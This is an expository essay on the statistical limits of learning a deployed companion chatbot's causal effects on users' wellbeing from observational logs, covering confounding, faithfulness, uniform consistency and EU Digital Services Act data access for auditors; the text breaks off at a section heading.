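# Finite-sample limits on learning a deployed AI's causal influence from observation

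## What an auditor wants to know and what the logs contain

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions, such as what a drug does to patients or what a tax does to prices. Its most trusted tool is the randomised experiment, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. Where nobody has run an experiment, there may still be an observational log, which records what a system did and what followed, without anyone having assigned the system's actions for the study. Companies that run AI systems hold enormous quantities of these logs, and regulators, academics and the companies themselves would like to learn from them how the systems affect people. Some obstacles to this shrink as the log grows, but those that come from not knowing why one person got one treatment and the next person another can remain however large the log is. Finite-sample limits concern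 what an auditor can guarantee from a given number of records.

### A companion chatbot

Suppose an auditor is examining a companion chatbot, a program that people talk to for friendship or emotional support. The company gives the auditor a log of everyone who registered an account, including those who never came back. For each person, the log contains the amount of use, the text of the conversations and the answer to a question about wellbeing one year later. It doesn't record how people felt before they registered. Distressed people are probably more likely to seek out a companion chatbot, and more likely to be doing badly a year later whether or not they use one. If the users turn out worse off than the non-users, the chatbot may have harmed them, or it may have attracted people who were already unwell.

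Published research has the same gap. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about twelve months later. People who kept up intensive use reported lower wellbeing and less time with other people in person. The associations were small. The path from earlier to later intensity of use and then to wellbeing had a standardised coefficient of −0.03. The researchers adjusted for wellbeing at the first survey, but they had recruited only people with more than a month on the platform, and about half had used it for over a year, so the baseline includes any effect the chatbots had already had. They measured time spent with others only in the second survey, alongside wellbeing, so a decline in that time could have come before the heavy use. Participants with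 low initial wellbeing were also more likely to return for the second survey, and heavy users were less likely to. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically and acknowledged that unobserved factors could still bias the results. The study is decent evidence that sustained use and lower wellbeing go together among these users, but much weaker evidence about which causes the other.

### The effect of use and the effect of an output

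The question "What does the chatbot do to its users?" can mean two things, and the difference matters a good deal for what an auditor can learn from a log.

One thing an auditor may want to know is the effect of use, which is how people fare with the chatbot compared with how the same people would fare without it. Users decide whether to use it, and the log doesn't record most of their reasons.

The other is the effect of an output. For example, when a user types that they feel lonely, the chatbot can invite them to keep talking or suggest that they call a friend. Here the system chooses, using only its inputs: the conversation so far, any stored memories of the user, and the company's standing instructions. Distress the user never showed cannot affect the reply. If the log contains all the inputs, the auditor has everything about the user that could have influenced the choice. If the company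 kept the conversations but discarded the memories or the instructions, the log is missing some of the possible causes.

Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, study the effect of outputs, which they call "steerability of consumption". In their example, an auditor wants to know how a video platform's recommendations change what people watch. This effect is the difference in expected viewing at time t between setting the platform's previous action to u′ and setting it to u. Even with complete logs, the auditor cannot simply compare viewing after each action, because last week's viewing influences both this week's recommendations and this week's viewing. The auditor also needs overlap, meaning that every action had a positive chance of being taken in every recorded situation. A system that always reacts to the same inputs in the same way violates this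 condition.

### Seeing and setting

A causal effect is the difference in an outcome between setting a cause to one value and setting it to another, for the same population. Write X = 1 for a person who uses the chatbot and X = 0 for one who does not, and Y = 1 for a person who is doing well a year later. The effect of use is then

θ = E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)],

where E stands for an average and "do" marks a value that someone sets from outside. The log offers a different quantity, E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0], the gap between people who happened to use the chatbot and people who happened not to.

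An invented population of 1,000 registered people shows how much the contents of the logs can differ from what an auditor wants to know. Half were in distress beforehand, and 80% of them became users, compared with 20% of the others.

| Before registering | Users | Users doing well | Non-users | Non-users doing well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distress | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Not in distress | 100 | 80 (80%) | 400 | 280 (70%) |
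| Everyone | 500 | 280 (56%) | 500 | 320 (64%) |

Within each group, the chatbot raises the share doing well by ten percentage points. Setting X = 1 for everybody would give 65%, the average of 50% and 80%, and setting X = 0 would give 55%, so θ is plus ten points. The auditor has only the bottom row, where users do eight points *worse* than non-users. Prior distress is a confounder, meaning that it influences both chatbot use and the outcome, and it is hidden because the log does not record it.

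The bottom row also fits a world in which distress does not affect who uses the chatbot and the chatbot lowers the share of people doing well by eight percentage points. Both worlds produce exactly the same distribution of X and Y. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, determines its value. The effect of use is not identifiable here, so even with a log of ten million people, the auditor could not tell which of the two worlds is the real one.

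Part of the difficulty is the wording of the question. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) point out in *Causal Inference* that the usual definitions assume a treatment has only one version. "Using the chatbot" may not be a single treatment if the company keeps changing the model, and Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether Character.AI had done so during their study. The definitions also assume no interference, meaning that one person's use does not affect other people's outcomes. The average effect can also depend on the population. In the table everyone gains equally, but if distressed people gained more than others, the average effect among actual users would exceed the average over everyone who registered, and an auditor would have to say which average the finding refers to.

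### Causal graphs and the assumptions behind them

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and no loops. The graph for the effect of chatbot use (X) on wellbeing (Y) also includes prior distress (Z), with arrows from Z to X, from Z to Y and from X to Y. Leaving out an arrow is a substantive claim, since omitting the one from X to Y would mean that the chatbot has no effect on wellbeing.

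What ties the graph to data is the Markov assumption: given its direct causes, each variable is independent of everything it does not affect. The chatbot's replies make a good illustration. Distress influences what the user types, and the typed text, with the other inputs, determines the odds of each reply. Once the auditor knows the inputs, learning that the user was distressed adds nothing to a prediction of the reply. In general the assumption lets one write the joint distribution as a product with one factor per variable. For the effect of use it reads

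p(z, x, y) = p(z) · p(x | z) · p(y | x, z).

Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, use this product to define what setting a variable means. Setting X = x removes the factor p(x | z), which describes how people come to use the chatbot, puts the fixed value in its place and leaves the other factors alone. In the diagram this amounts to erasing every arrow into X. The two averages are then

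setting: E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y | x, z] · p(z)

seeing: E[Y | X = x] = Σ E[Y | x, z] · p(z | x)

with both sums running over the values of z. They differ only in the weights. Setting uses the mix of distressed and undistressed people in the whole population, and seeing uses the mix among those who chose x, which in the table is 80% distressed for users and 20% for non-users.

Another assumption is that intervening leaves the other factors unchanged. Wang and colleagues note that this can fail when intervening changes how people behave or report their outcomes. For example, a person assigned to a companion chatbot in an experiment may respond to it differently from someone who sought one out.

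The Markov assumption runs from graph to data: a missing arrow implies an independence. To argue in the other direction, from an independence in the data to a missing arrow, one needs faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the population comes from missing arrows and none from effects that cancel exactly. Robins and colleagues illustrate the danger with smoking and disease, and their arithmetic carries over to the chatbot. Let the variables now be continuous, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose

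X = aZ + noise, Y = bX + cZ + noise.

The covariance of use and later wellbeing is b + ac. Suppose distress strongly increases use (a = 0.9) and strongly lowers wellbeing (c = −0.8), while the chatbot helps a great deal (b = 0.72). Then b + ac = 0.72 − 0.72 = 0, so use and wellbeing are uncorrelated, and an auditor who concluded that the chatbot does nothing would be wrong. The faithfulness assumption excludes this case. The usual defence of the assumption is that exact cancellation requires b = −ac, and the combinations of a, b and c that satisfy this equation take up zero volume in the space of all combinations. Robins and colleagues add that researchers often rely on faithfulness without noticing, for instance when they drop a variable from a study because its regression coefficient is close to zero. The defence covers only exact cancellation, and a near-cancellation such as b + ac = 0.001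 still satisfies faithfulness.

### Pointwise and uniform consistency

An auditor who reports "no effect" or "an effect" wants to give an error rate with the finding. Statisticians call a procedure consistent if it stops making mistakes as data accumulate. (Wang and colleagues warn that causal inference also has an unrelated "consistency assumption", which equates a person's observed outcome with the outcome they would have under the treatment they received.) Statistical consistency has a weak and a strong form, and only the strong form is of much use to an auditor.

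Robins and colleagues consider a test φₙ that takes n records and returns 0 for "no effect", 1 for "an effect" or 2 for "no decision". Allowing the third verdict is reasonable, since some data are compatible with both answers, but they exclude tests that always return 2. Let P be a possible truth, meaning a causal graph together with a distribution over all its variables, including hidden ones. Let N be the set of truths in which the effect is zero, A the set in which it is not, and A(δ) the set in which its size is at least δ. Write Pⁿ(…) for the probability of a verdict when the n records come from P.

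Pointwise consistency means that for each possible truth the error probability goes to zero as data grow:

- for every P in N, Pⁿ(φₙ = 1) → 0
- for every P in A, Pⁿ(φₙ = 0) → 0

Uniform consistency places a supremum, the least upper bound over a whole set of truths, inside the limit:

- sup over P in N of Pⁿ(φₙ = 1) → 0
- for every δ > 0, sup over P in A(δ) of Pⁿ(φₙ = 0) → 0

In the pointwise version, the number of records n needed to bring the error below 5% may depend on the truth, with no upper limit. The auditor does not know the truth and so does not know how many records are enough. In the uniform version, for any tolerated error ε and smallest effect of interest δ, there is a number n₀ such that with n₀ or more records, both kinds of error stay below ε under every allowed truth. An auditor can write n₀ into a plan before opening the log.

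A simpler, non-causal task shows what the supremum and the δ each contribute. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot ever gives a certain forbidden reply, and reports "never" if none appears in n replies drawn at random. If the true rate is p, the probability of wrongly reporting "never" is (1 − p)ⁿ. Bringing this below 5% takes about 3,000 replies for a rate of one in a thousand and about 300,000 for one in a hundred thousand. The error goes to zero for every rate above zero, but no single n covers all of them. For any n, the auditor will almost certainly miss rates that are low enough, so the supremum of (1 − p)ⁿ over all p > 0 is 1. If the auditor promises only to catch rates of at least δ = 0.001, the worst case is p = 0.001, and 3,000 replies are enough. The test is uniformly consistent because the definition only requires the worst-case error over rates of at least δ to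 go to zero as n grows, for each fixed δ > 0.

The same kind of guarantee exists for associations. Robins and colleagues note that there are uniformly consistent tests for the gap in outcomes between users and non-users, which depends only on variables in the log. They also proved that with a hidden confounder, no uniformly consistent test of the causal effect exists, even under faithfulness. Restricting attention to large effects no longer helps, because a hidden confounder can make even a large effect's trace in the log arbitrarily faint.

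### Who audits, and with what access

Teams inside the company are in the strongest position because they hold the logs and the system that produced them, and they can run experiments. Cheng and colleagues describe A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users, as standard in the industry. Outside investigators may be unable to intervene at all.

Some outside audits are required by law. The main example is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which reserves its heaviest duties for very large platforms and search engines, meaning those used each month by at least 10% of the EU population, or about 45 million people (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These services publish yearly assessments of the risks they create, and independent auditors assess their safeguards. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir,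 2026) describes the resulting documents as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand.

These rules began to cover chatbots only recently, when the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the added duties, which include assessing risks to users' physical and mental well-being (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The search engine label is an odd fit, reportedly used because the Act has no category for very large AI services (Bruns 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). It is unsettled whether the duties cover ordinary conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must assess along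 with search, but they leave the question open. A companion chatbot with a few million European users would fall below the threshold for designation.

Under Article 40(12) of the Act, independent researchers can ask a designated service directly for data that is already publicly accessible. For internal data, they must apply under Article 40(4) and be vetted by a national regulator. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guidance page from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that the request is necessary and proportionate, and commit to publishing the results free of charge.

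The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Its examples of what vetted researchers can request cover much more than a usage log: what individual users saw and how they engaged with it, the data used to personalise recommendations, changelogs of moderation systems, and the results of A/B tests. This is close to what an auditor would want for studying the effect of an output, since it could include the system's inputs as well as its actions, and perhaps an experiment the company has already run. Access may be limited to a secure environment operated by the company or a third party. Commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing access.

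The regulation is less useful for measuring the effect of use. The right covers data that the company holds, but does not include having a new experiment run. A company can also ask the regulator to amend a request because it has no access to the data, for example because the data do not exist. The companion chatbot's company would give that reply to a request for data on users' state of mind before they registered.

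## Why no sample size is enough when hidden causes are possible

The auditor of the companion chatbot has no record of how people felt before they registered. Robins and colleagues analyse this situation under assumptions that favour the auditor. Possible hidden causes Z are known to come before use X, which comes before wellbeing Y. X and Y each take two values, Z takes finitely many, and the Markov and faithfulness assumptions both hold. Even so, by their first theorem, a uniformly consistent test of the effect exists only if the log contains Z.

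Two of the four authors, Scheines and Spirtes, had helped invent the methods that the theorem limits. These methods infer causal arrows from patterns of independence in data, and their inventors had proved that they converge on the truth. That seemed to contradict the usual view among statisticians that nobody can estimate an effect consistently from observation when hidden confounders are possible. Robins and colleagues reconcile the two views. The methods are pointwise consistent, but no method, Bayesian ones included, is uniformly consistent.

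### What pointwise consistency offers the auditor

For the chatbot, the pointwise consistent test uses the gap between the share of users and the share of non-users who are doing well. If the gap is smaller than √(log n / n), the verdict is "no effect", and otherwise it is "no decision". The cut-off is about 3 percentage points for 10,000 people and about 0.4 points for a million. If the chatbot does have an effect, faithfulness guarantees some gap in the population. The cut-off eventually shrinks below that gap, and from then on the wrong verdict of "no effect" becomes less and less likely.

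This test never returns "an effect", because a hidden cause could account for any gap in wellbeing. With only use and wellbeing in the log, an auditor can conclude that the chatbot has no effect but never that it has one, even with unlimited data. Nor can the auditor confirm a particular size of effect, such as a ten-point gain. Robins and colleagues note that every pointwise consistent test for that question is trivial, meaning that it never settles on an answer.

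A third recorded variable can make it possible to conclude that use affects wellbeing. Suppose the log also shows whether a person's phone displays the chatbot's notifications. Notifications are associated with more use and lower wellbeing, but among people with the same level of use they no longer predict wellbeing. Under faithfulness, this implies that use affects wellbeing and that no hidden variable influences both. If distress did influence both, users without notifications would tend to be more distressed than users with them, since something else must have led them to use the chatbot, and notifications would still predict wellbeing among users. Wasserman, one of Robins's coauthors, regards this inference as a warning sign, remarking in lecture notes on causal inference that the procedure has in effect concluded from three columns of data that the universe contains no confounders. The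 second theorem of Robins and colleagues shows that this case, too, has pointwise consistent tests but no uniformly consistent one.

### A hidden cause with four values

Robins and colleagues prove the first theorem by showing that any test that sometimes reaches a verdict can be badly wrong, whichever verdict it reaches.

Start with a test that settles on "an effect" in some world where the chatbot really has one. As the log grows, the probability of that verdict approaches 1. Robins and colleagues now construct another world that produces the same log without any effect. The invented population of 1,000 people from earlier will do as an example. Let the hidden cause Z sort people into four types, in the same proportions as in that log:

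| Hidden type | Share of people | Uses the chatbot | Doing well a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 22% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 32% | No | Yes |
| 4 | 18% | No | No |

In this world, a person's type determines both chatbot use and wellbeing, and neither affects the other. If someone made everybody use the chatbot, or took it away from everybody, 60% would be doing well. The log still shows 56% of users and 64% of non-users doing well. The same log can therefore come from a chatbot that raises the share of people doing well by ten points, one that lowers it by eight, or one that has no effect.

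The test uses only data on use and wellbeing, which have the same joint distribution in both worlds. It therefore reports an effect with the same probability, approaching 1, in both worlds, including the one with no effect. The construction works for any joint distribution of two yes-or-no variables, because one can always make each of the four possible combinations a hidden type.

Uniform consistency has to hold for every truth that the assumptions allow, and they allow the four types, even though nobody's wellbeing a year from now is actually settled before they register. An auditor who wants to exclude the four types needs a further assumption about the world, which can't be derived from the log. The problem also arises in realistic cases, such as the earlier example in which ordinary distress reversed the sign of the effect.

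### A large effect that looks like independence

The other half of the proof concerns a test that settles on "no effect" in some world where that is true. If use and wellbeing are associated in that world, the counterexample is easy, since a chatbot that causes the whole association would produce the same log. The harder case is the one in which they are independent. Here is a version of the construction with invented numbers, where Z is severe isolation before registering:

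| Before registering | Users | Users doing well | Non-users | Non-users doing well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 180 | 0 (0%) | 20 | 0 (0%) |
| Not isolated | 320 | 300 (94%) | 480 | 300 (62.5%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 300 (60%) | 500 | 300 (60%) |

The chatbot does nothing for isolated people and helps everyone else a great deal. If everybody used it, 75% of the population would be doing well, compared with 50% if nobody did, so its effect is plus 25 percentage points. The log still shows no association between using the chatbot and doing well, because most isolated people became users.

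Faithfulness excludes this world because the independence comes from an exact cancellation, but it allows worlds almost identical to it. If the chance of doing well were three in a hundred million higher among users who aren't isolated, use and wellbeing would be very slightly associated, the distribution would be faithful, and the effect would still be 25 points.

Statisticians measure how easy two distributions are to tell apart by their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. If the distributions of one record are a distance t apart, then the distributions of n independent records are at most n × t apart. The nudge moves the distribution of one record by about one in a hundred million, so for a log of a million people the distance is at most 1%. A test that returns "no effect" with 95% probability when the chatbot does nothing will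 therefore return it with at least 94% probability when the nudge is present. For a log of a billion people, a smaller nudge keeps the distance within the same 1%.

In each of these worlds, the association can be detected in a large enough log, and the pointwise consistent test then switches from "no effect" to "no decision". But for each sample size there is a world in which the test has not yet switched, and the worst-case error tends to 1 as the sample size grows.

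### What 97,000 users would buy

In the earlier linear model, distress (a = 0.9, c = −0.8) exactly hides the large benefit of use (b = 0.72). Setting a person's use one standard deviation higher raises their wellbeing by 0.72 standard deviations.

Now make distress very slightly less damaging, with c = −0.79. The correlation becomes

b + ac = 0.72 − 0.711 = 0.009.

The cancellation is no longer exact, and faithfulness holds. For a two-sided test at the 5% level to detect a correlation ρ of this size with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of success, the auditor needs roughly

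n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² / ρ² = 7.85 / 0.000081 ≈ 97,000 users.

With 10,000 users, the test would miss the correlation about 85% of the time, and an auditor who took a missed correlation to mean "no effect" would overlook a very large benefit. If c were −0.799, the correlation would be 0.0009 and the auditor would need 9.7 million users to detect it.

Suppose the company has 97,000 users and the auditor finds the correlation. The verdict is then "no conclusion", because a correlation of 0.009 is exactly what the auditor would see if the chatbot did nothing (b = 0) and distress weakly influenced both use and wellbeing, say with a = 0.09 and c = 0.1. The additional data have only replaced a wrong answer with no answer. If the log had recorded prior distress, about 80 users would have been enough to detect the effect with the same power, because the auditor could have compared equally distressed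 people.

### Estimates, intervals, time order and extra columns

An auditor cannot avoid the problem by estimating the effect instead of testing for it. Robins and colleagues show this in their third theorem, even though they allow an estimator to decline to give a number. With that option, some estimators are pointwise consistent, but none is uniformly consistent unless the log contains the confounders.

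Their fourth theorem is about confidence intervals, and it may be the most awkward for auditors, who usually report findings as intervals. A 95% confidence interval is by definition a guarantee about the worst case, so it has no useful pointwise version. Robins and colleagues prove that no interval for the effect can keep this guarantee and also exclude wrong values as the log grows. If such an interval existed, checking whether it contained zero would be a uniformly consistent test for an effect, but no such test exists. Wasserman tells his students that the only valid interval is the entire real line, which is true when the outcome is unbounded. A yes-or-no outcome limits the possible effect somewhat, but never enough to exclude zero.

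Statistical software will still print a narrow interval. With a million people in the same proportions as the first example, it would report that users do eight points worse than non-users, plus or minus 0.2 points. That interval is correct for the association, but its 95% confidence level does not apply if a report presents it as an interval for the chatbot's effect.

The problem can arise even without hidden confounders. In their fifth theorem, Robins and colleagues assume that there are none but that the time order is unknown. This is the case in a single survey that asks people about their chatbot use and their loneliness on the same day, because either could lead to the other. Two further variables can sometimes settle the direction. Suppose notifications and a friend's recommendation are both associated with more use and are independent of each other, and neither predicts loneliness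 among people with the same level of use. Then, under faithfulness, use affects loneliness. If loneliness affected use instead, a heavy user who had neither notifications nor a recommendation would probably be lonely, so both variables would help predict loneliness. A pointwise consistent test can use this pattern to determine the direction, but a uniformly consistent test cannot, because a world in which loneliness affects use can come arbitrarily close to producing the same pattern. An auditor can still test directly for no effect, because with two variables and no confounder, the absence of an association means that neither affects the other, whatever their order.

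Collecting more columns, such as age, location, time of day or the text of every conversation, does not solve the problem in linear models with normally distributed variables. For these models, the sixth theorem shows that no uniformly consistent test of the effect exists as long as every causal graph remains possible, including graphs with hidden variables, whatever else the auditor measures. Suppose a model of all the recorded variables fits the data with a coefficient of z′ on the arrow from use to wellbeing. Add one hidden variable that influences use with strength x and wellbeing with strength y. In the equations for the correlations, z + xy now replaces z′, where z is the real effect. For any z, x and y can be chosen to make z + xy as close to z′ as one likes. The other columns stay the same, so they do not help the auditor determine z.

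This is still the accepted view of sample size. Ni's (2026) review of more recent methods, *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, starts from the point that more data give a better picture of the observed distribution but cannot separate explanations that produce the same one. Ni adds that finite-sample guarantees for methods based on independence often require a numerical lower bound on the strength of the relevant associations.

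### When the log contains every confounder

Suppose the company had asked about everything, including mood, sleep, friendships, money and health. If the auditor somehow knew that no confounder was missing, the effect would be identifiable. By the first theorem, a uniformly consistent test then exists, but the theorem assumes that Z takes a fixed, finite number of values. This assumption soon fails with real questionnaires and conversations.

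When Z is distress and takes two values, the auditor compares users with non-users among the distressed, does the same among the others, and combines the two results. If Z is instead the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, it has about a million possible values, and a log of ten million people has on average fewer than ten people for each. With 30 questions there are about a billion possible values, and most have nobody. If Z is continuous, or includes the text of a conversation, practically no two people have the same value. Robins and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Robins and Ritov, point out that in these circumstances no uniformly consistent test exists, even when the auditor has measured every variable that precedes use and wellbeing. To get such a test, the auditor has to assume something about how smoothly or simply either use or wellbeing depends on Z.

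Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, consider tests of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous Z. They call a test valid at the 5% level if it raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time under every distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z. They prove that every such test also detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time, however strong the dependence and however large the sample. An auditor who applies such a test to a log is therefore no more likely to detect a real effect than one who ignores the log and reports an effect at random 5% of the time.

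The four hidden types help explain how this can happen. Suppose the auditor has measured each person's distress score, a number with endless decimals, and the digits from the twentieth place onwards encode which of the four types the person is. The exact score then fixes both use and wellbeing, so an auditor who knows it can learn nothing more about one from the other. But use and wellbeing look dependent to anyone who compares people whose scores are only similar. A test could search the digits for one particular code, but there are infinitely many codes and it cannot guard against them all.

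Shah and Peters show that valid tests cannot detect even some dependent distributions that are a total variation distance of at least 1/24 from every conditionally independent one. The "no effect" hypothesis contains so many strange distributions that a test valid for all of them can almost never report a dependence, even when the dependence is not faint like the ones that defeat tests under faithfulness. By contrast, when there is no Z to condition on, shuffling one column of the data gives a test with an exact false alarm rate and a good chance of finding a dependence.

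I would give this obstacle less weight than unmeasured confounding, and Shah and Peters offer a way round it. The auditor predicts use and wellbeing separately from Z, then checks whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. The test has the right false alarm rate in large samples if the product of the two mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than 1/n, which is achievable when average use and average wellbeing vary reasonably smoothly with Z. The auditor can assume such smoothness with some confidence, because tiny differences in a distress score are unlikely to matter much, but the assumption may be demanding when the inputs are as rich as conversations. Shah and Peters also mention that conditional independence becomes testable if the probability of X given Z is known, which matters for an auditor with access to the system.

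### Bayesian convergence and its price

Robins and colleagues call the implications for observational studies controversial and leave open what to do about them. One option they list is to keep using methods that meet a weaker standard. The most intuitive case for this option is Bayesian. A uniform guarantee has to hold even in the worst case, but the worlds that break it look like unlikely coincidences, so one might ask how probable they are.

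A Bayesian auditor assigns a prior probability to each of the eight possible graphs made from the arrows Z to X, Z to Y and X to Y, and a smooth prior density to the strengths of the arrows. Suppose there is no association between use and wellbeing in a log of n people. Either nothing connects the two, or a hidden cause and a real effect nearly cancel. The second explanation fits only if the cancellation is accurate to within about 1/√n, which has a probability roughly proportional to 1/√n under a smooth prior. The odds therefore shift toward the first explanation by a factor that grows like √n. With a fixed prior, the posterior odds of an effect go to zero as n grows, and the auditor can conclude that the chatbot has no effect on wellbeing.

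Learning from observation whether use affects wellbeing depends on the prior probability that nothing hidden influences both. Robins and Wasserman, in *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association without Background Knowledge*, prove that if this probability is small relative to the sample size, the data alone cannot identify the causal relationship, even under faithfulness. The factor of √n is then too small to overcome the low prior probability of no confounding, so the posterior odds of an effect never become decisive. They argue that this is the realistic case in epidemiology, economics and social science, where there are so many possible common causes that it would be surprising if none affected both variables.

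If twenty possible hidden causes, such as bereavement, insomnia, unemployment and a recent move, each have an independent 50% chance of affecting both chatbot use and wellbeing, the prior probability that none does is about one in a million. For √n to outweigh that, the log would have to cover roughly a trillion people.

The argument depends on treating a negligible confounder the same as a powerful one. An auditor who believes that hidden causes are everywhere but mostly weak could still rule out a large effect. Robins and Wasserman themselves conclude that *small* effects can never be reliably ruled in or out, and they also warn against inferring causation from fairly large associations without knowledge of the subject. Sensitivity analysis addresses how strong the confounding could be, which an auditor can't determine from the log.

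### Defences of weaker convergence

Some philosophers and statisticians accept the impossibility results but deny that they discredit causal discovery. *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification* (Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, 2012) first proves a further negative result. If the truth might be any linear model with normally distributed noise, or any network of discrete variables, then a consistent method can be forced to reverse its conclusions. At one sample size it reports with near certainty that X causes Y, and at a larger one that Y causes X. It can be made to reverse as many times as there are unconnected variables left to bring in, however strong the arrow between X and Y is. This happens because the direction of a strong arrow can depend on whether a much weaker association exists, and weak associations only show up in larger samples.

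Simulations demonstrated this with four published algorithms, each run on 100 simulated samples at every sample size. The algorithms tended to find the true arrow, abandon it as the samples grew, and later return to it, although one reversed fully only after a small change to the example. Two also wavered unnecessarily at around 10,000 records because they deduced some independences from others instead of checking them.

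Kelly and Mayo-Wilson conclude that since no consistent method can avoid reversals, the best methods are those that converge with as few as possible, and that these methods prefer simpler graphs. This is a good reason to choose one algorithm over another, though it is much less useful to an auditor. Yearly auditors could retract a finding, but a regulator may already have acted on it, and the data would have contained no sign of the coming reversal.

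Some models allow a stronger guarantee. If relationships are linear, the noise is not normally distributed and there are no hidden confounders, the auditor can learn the direction of an arrow from the data even without faithfulness. Ni explains that this is possible because predicting the effect from the cause leaves errors that are independent of the cause, whereas predicting the cause from the effect leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the effect but still depend on it. Genin, in *Statistical Undecidability in Linear, Non-Gaussian Causal Models*, calls the direction in this setting statistically decidable, which means that for any chosen error rate, some method converges on the truth and keeps the probability of reporting the wrong direction below that rate at every sample size. The method reports no direction until the evidence is clear. The auditor can't say in advance how much data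 that will take, but can put an error rate on a direction once the method has reported one.

Decidability, a standard between pointwise and uniform consistency, would help an auditor. But Genin shows that causal direction is no longer decidable once hidden confounders are possible, which is the case that matters here, and that conclusions about direction can again reverse as the sample grows. Direction becomes decidable again if we also assume that no noise term has a normally distributed component, but this is hard to verify for something like a wellbeing score. Even then, the method would establish whether use influences wellbeing, but not by how much.

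Lin and Zhang (2018), in *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem*, defend weaker convergence on more general grounds. They object to the habit of adding assumptions until consistency becomes possible. Faithfulness is usually defended on the grounds that it fails only on a set of zero volume, but infinitely many other assumptions share this property, so it gives no reason to choose faithfulness in particular. They advise keeping only the assumptions one has reason to believe, then looking for the best kind of convergence still achievable. They show that, assuming only the Markov condition and independent records, a method can converge on the true structure almost everywhere, in the sense that every neighbourhood contains a region with no exceptions. The method can also be *locally* uniform, so that a low error probability stays low under small changes in the true distribution.

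Lin and Zhang's result applies to causal structures among observed variables, so it doesn't cover unlogged prior distress. Local uniformity also gives a sample size that works for one possible truth and others close to it, so the auditor would need to know roughly where the truth lies to use it. Lin and Zhang acknowledge that global uniformity can't be achieved under their assumptions.

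## Assuming that causal effects do not nearly cancel

Under faithfulness, an auditor wrongly reports "no effect" because something else almost cancels a large effect, leaving only a weak correlation in the log. One response is to assume that such near-cancellation does not happen. In *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, Zhang and Spirtes (2003) suggest that researchers who drop variables with small regression coefficients already make a similar assumption, that a small correlation means a small effect. They formalize this idea as assumptions that can be used to prove theorems.

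### Strong faithfulness

Zhang and Spirtes work with linear models and normally distributed noise. In these models, two variables are independent given a set of others exactly when their partial correlation is zero. A partial correlation, written ρ(a, b | C), is the correlation left between a and b after one removes whatever the variables in C can linearly predict. Faithfulness requires it to differ from zero whenever the causal graph allows a and b to be dependent given C. Strong faithfulness replaces zero with a fixed threshold λ between 0 and 1:

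|ρ(a, b | C)| > λ whenever the graph allows a and b to be dependent given C.

The inequality must hold for every pair of recorded variables and every set C of other recorded variables, including the empty set. With λ = 0, this condition is ordinary faithfulness. In the earlier example, distress nearly cancelled a benefit of 0.72, leaving a correlation of only 0.009 between use and wellbeing. Strong faithfulness with λ = 0.01 excludes that case.

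Fixing the threshold λ limits how weak a correlation the auditor must detect, just as fixing the smallest rate worth detecting limits how rare a reply the auditor must find in the search for a forbidden chatbot reply. To test one correlation with a 5% chance of error in either direction, the auditor needs about 13/λ² records, which is 1,300 for λ = 0.1, 130,000 for λ = 0.01 and 13 million for λ = 0.001. Learning a whole graph takes one such test for each pair of variables and each set C. Ten variables form 45 pairs with 256 possible sets for each, which makes 11,520 tests. Keeping the chance of any error below 5% across all of them takes roughly 80/λ² records, or 800,000 for λ = 0.01. The auditor can calculate this number before opening the log. Zhang and Spirtes prove that under strong faithfulness the standard algorithms for learning causal graphs are uniformly consistent without modification.

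Their proof allows hidden confounders, but where confounding is present, the auditor of the companion chatbot may be unable to reach a verdict. Under strong faithfulness, a real effect of use on wellbeing would have to leave a correlation above λ in the log, so the auditor could report "no effect" with a known error rate whenever the correlation fell below λ. But a hidden confounder would also have to leave a correlation above λ. Distress almost certainly influences both use and wellbeing, so the auditor would find a correlation and have to report "no conclusion". Adding a column for notifications doesn't help, because the pattern that would reveal an effect of use does not appear when distress influences both use and wellbeing.

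Zhang and Spirtes do not try to show that the assumption is plausible, but they note that for any smooth prior over the strengths of the arrows, a small enough λ makes a violation as improbable as one likes. However, a λ that small may require more records than anyone has. There is also a ceiling on λ. If three independent causes influence one outcome, their correlations with it cannot all exceed 1/√3, or about 0.58. Likewise, a hundred independent causes cannot all have correlations above 0.1, and wellbeing has a great many causes. Zhang and Spirtes mainly argue that something like strong faithfulness is close to necessary, because without substantial background knowledge it is hard to see how else to get a uniform guarantee.

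### A threshold that shrinks as the log grows

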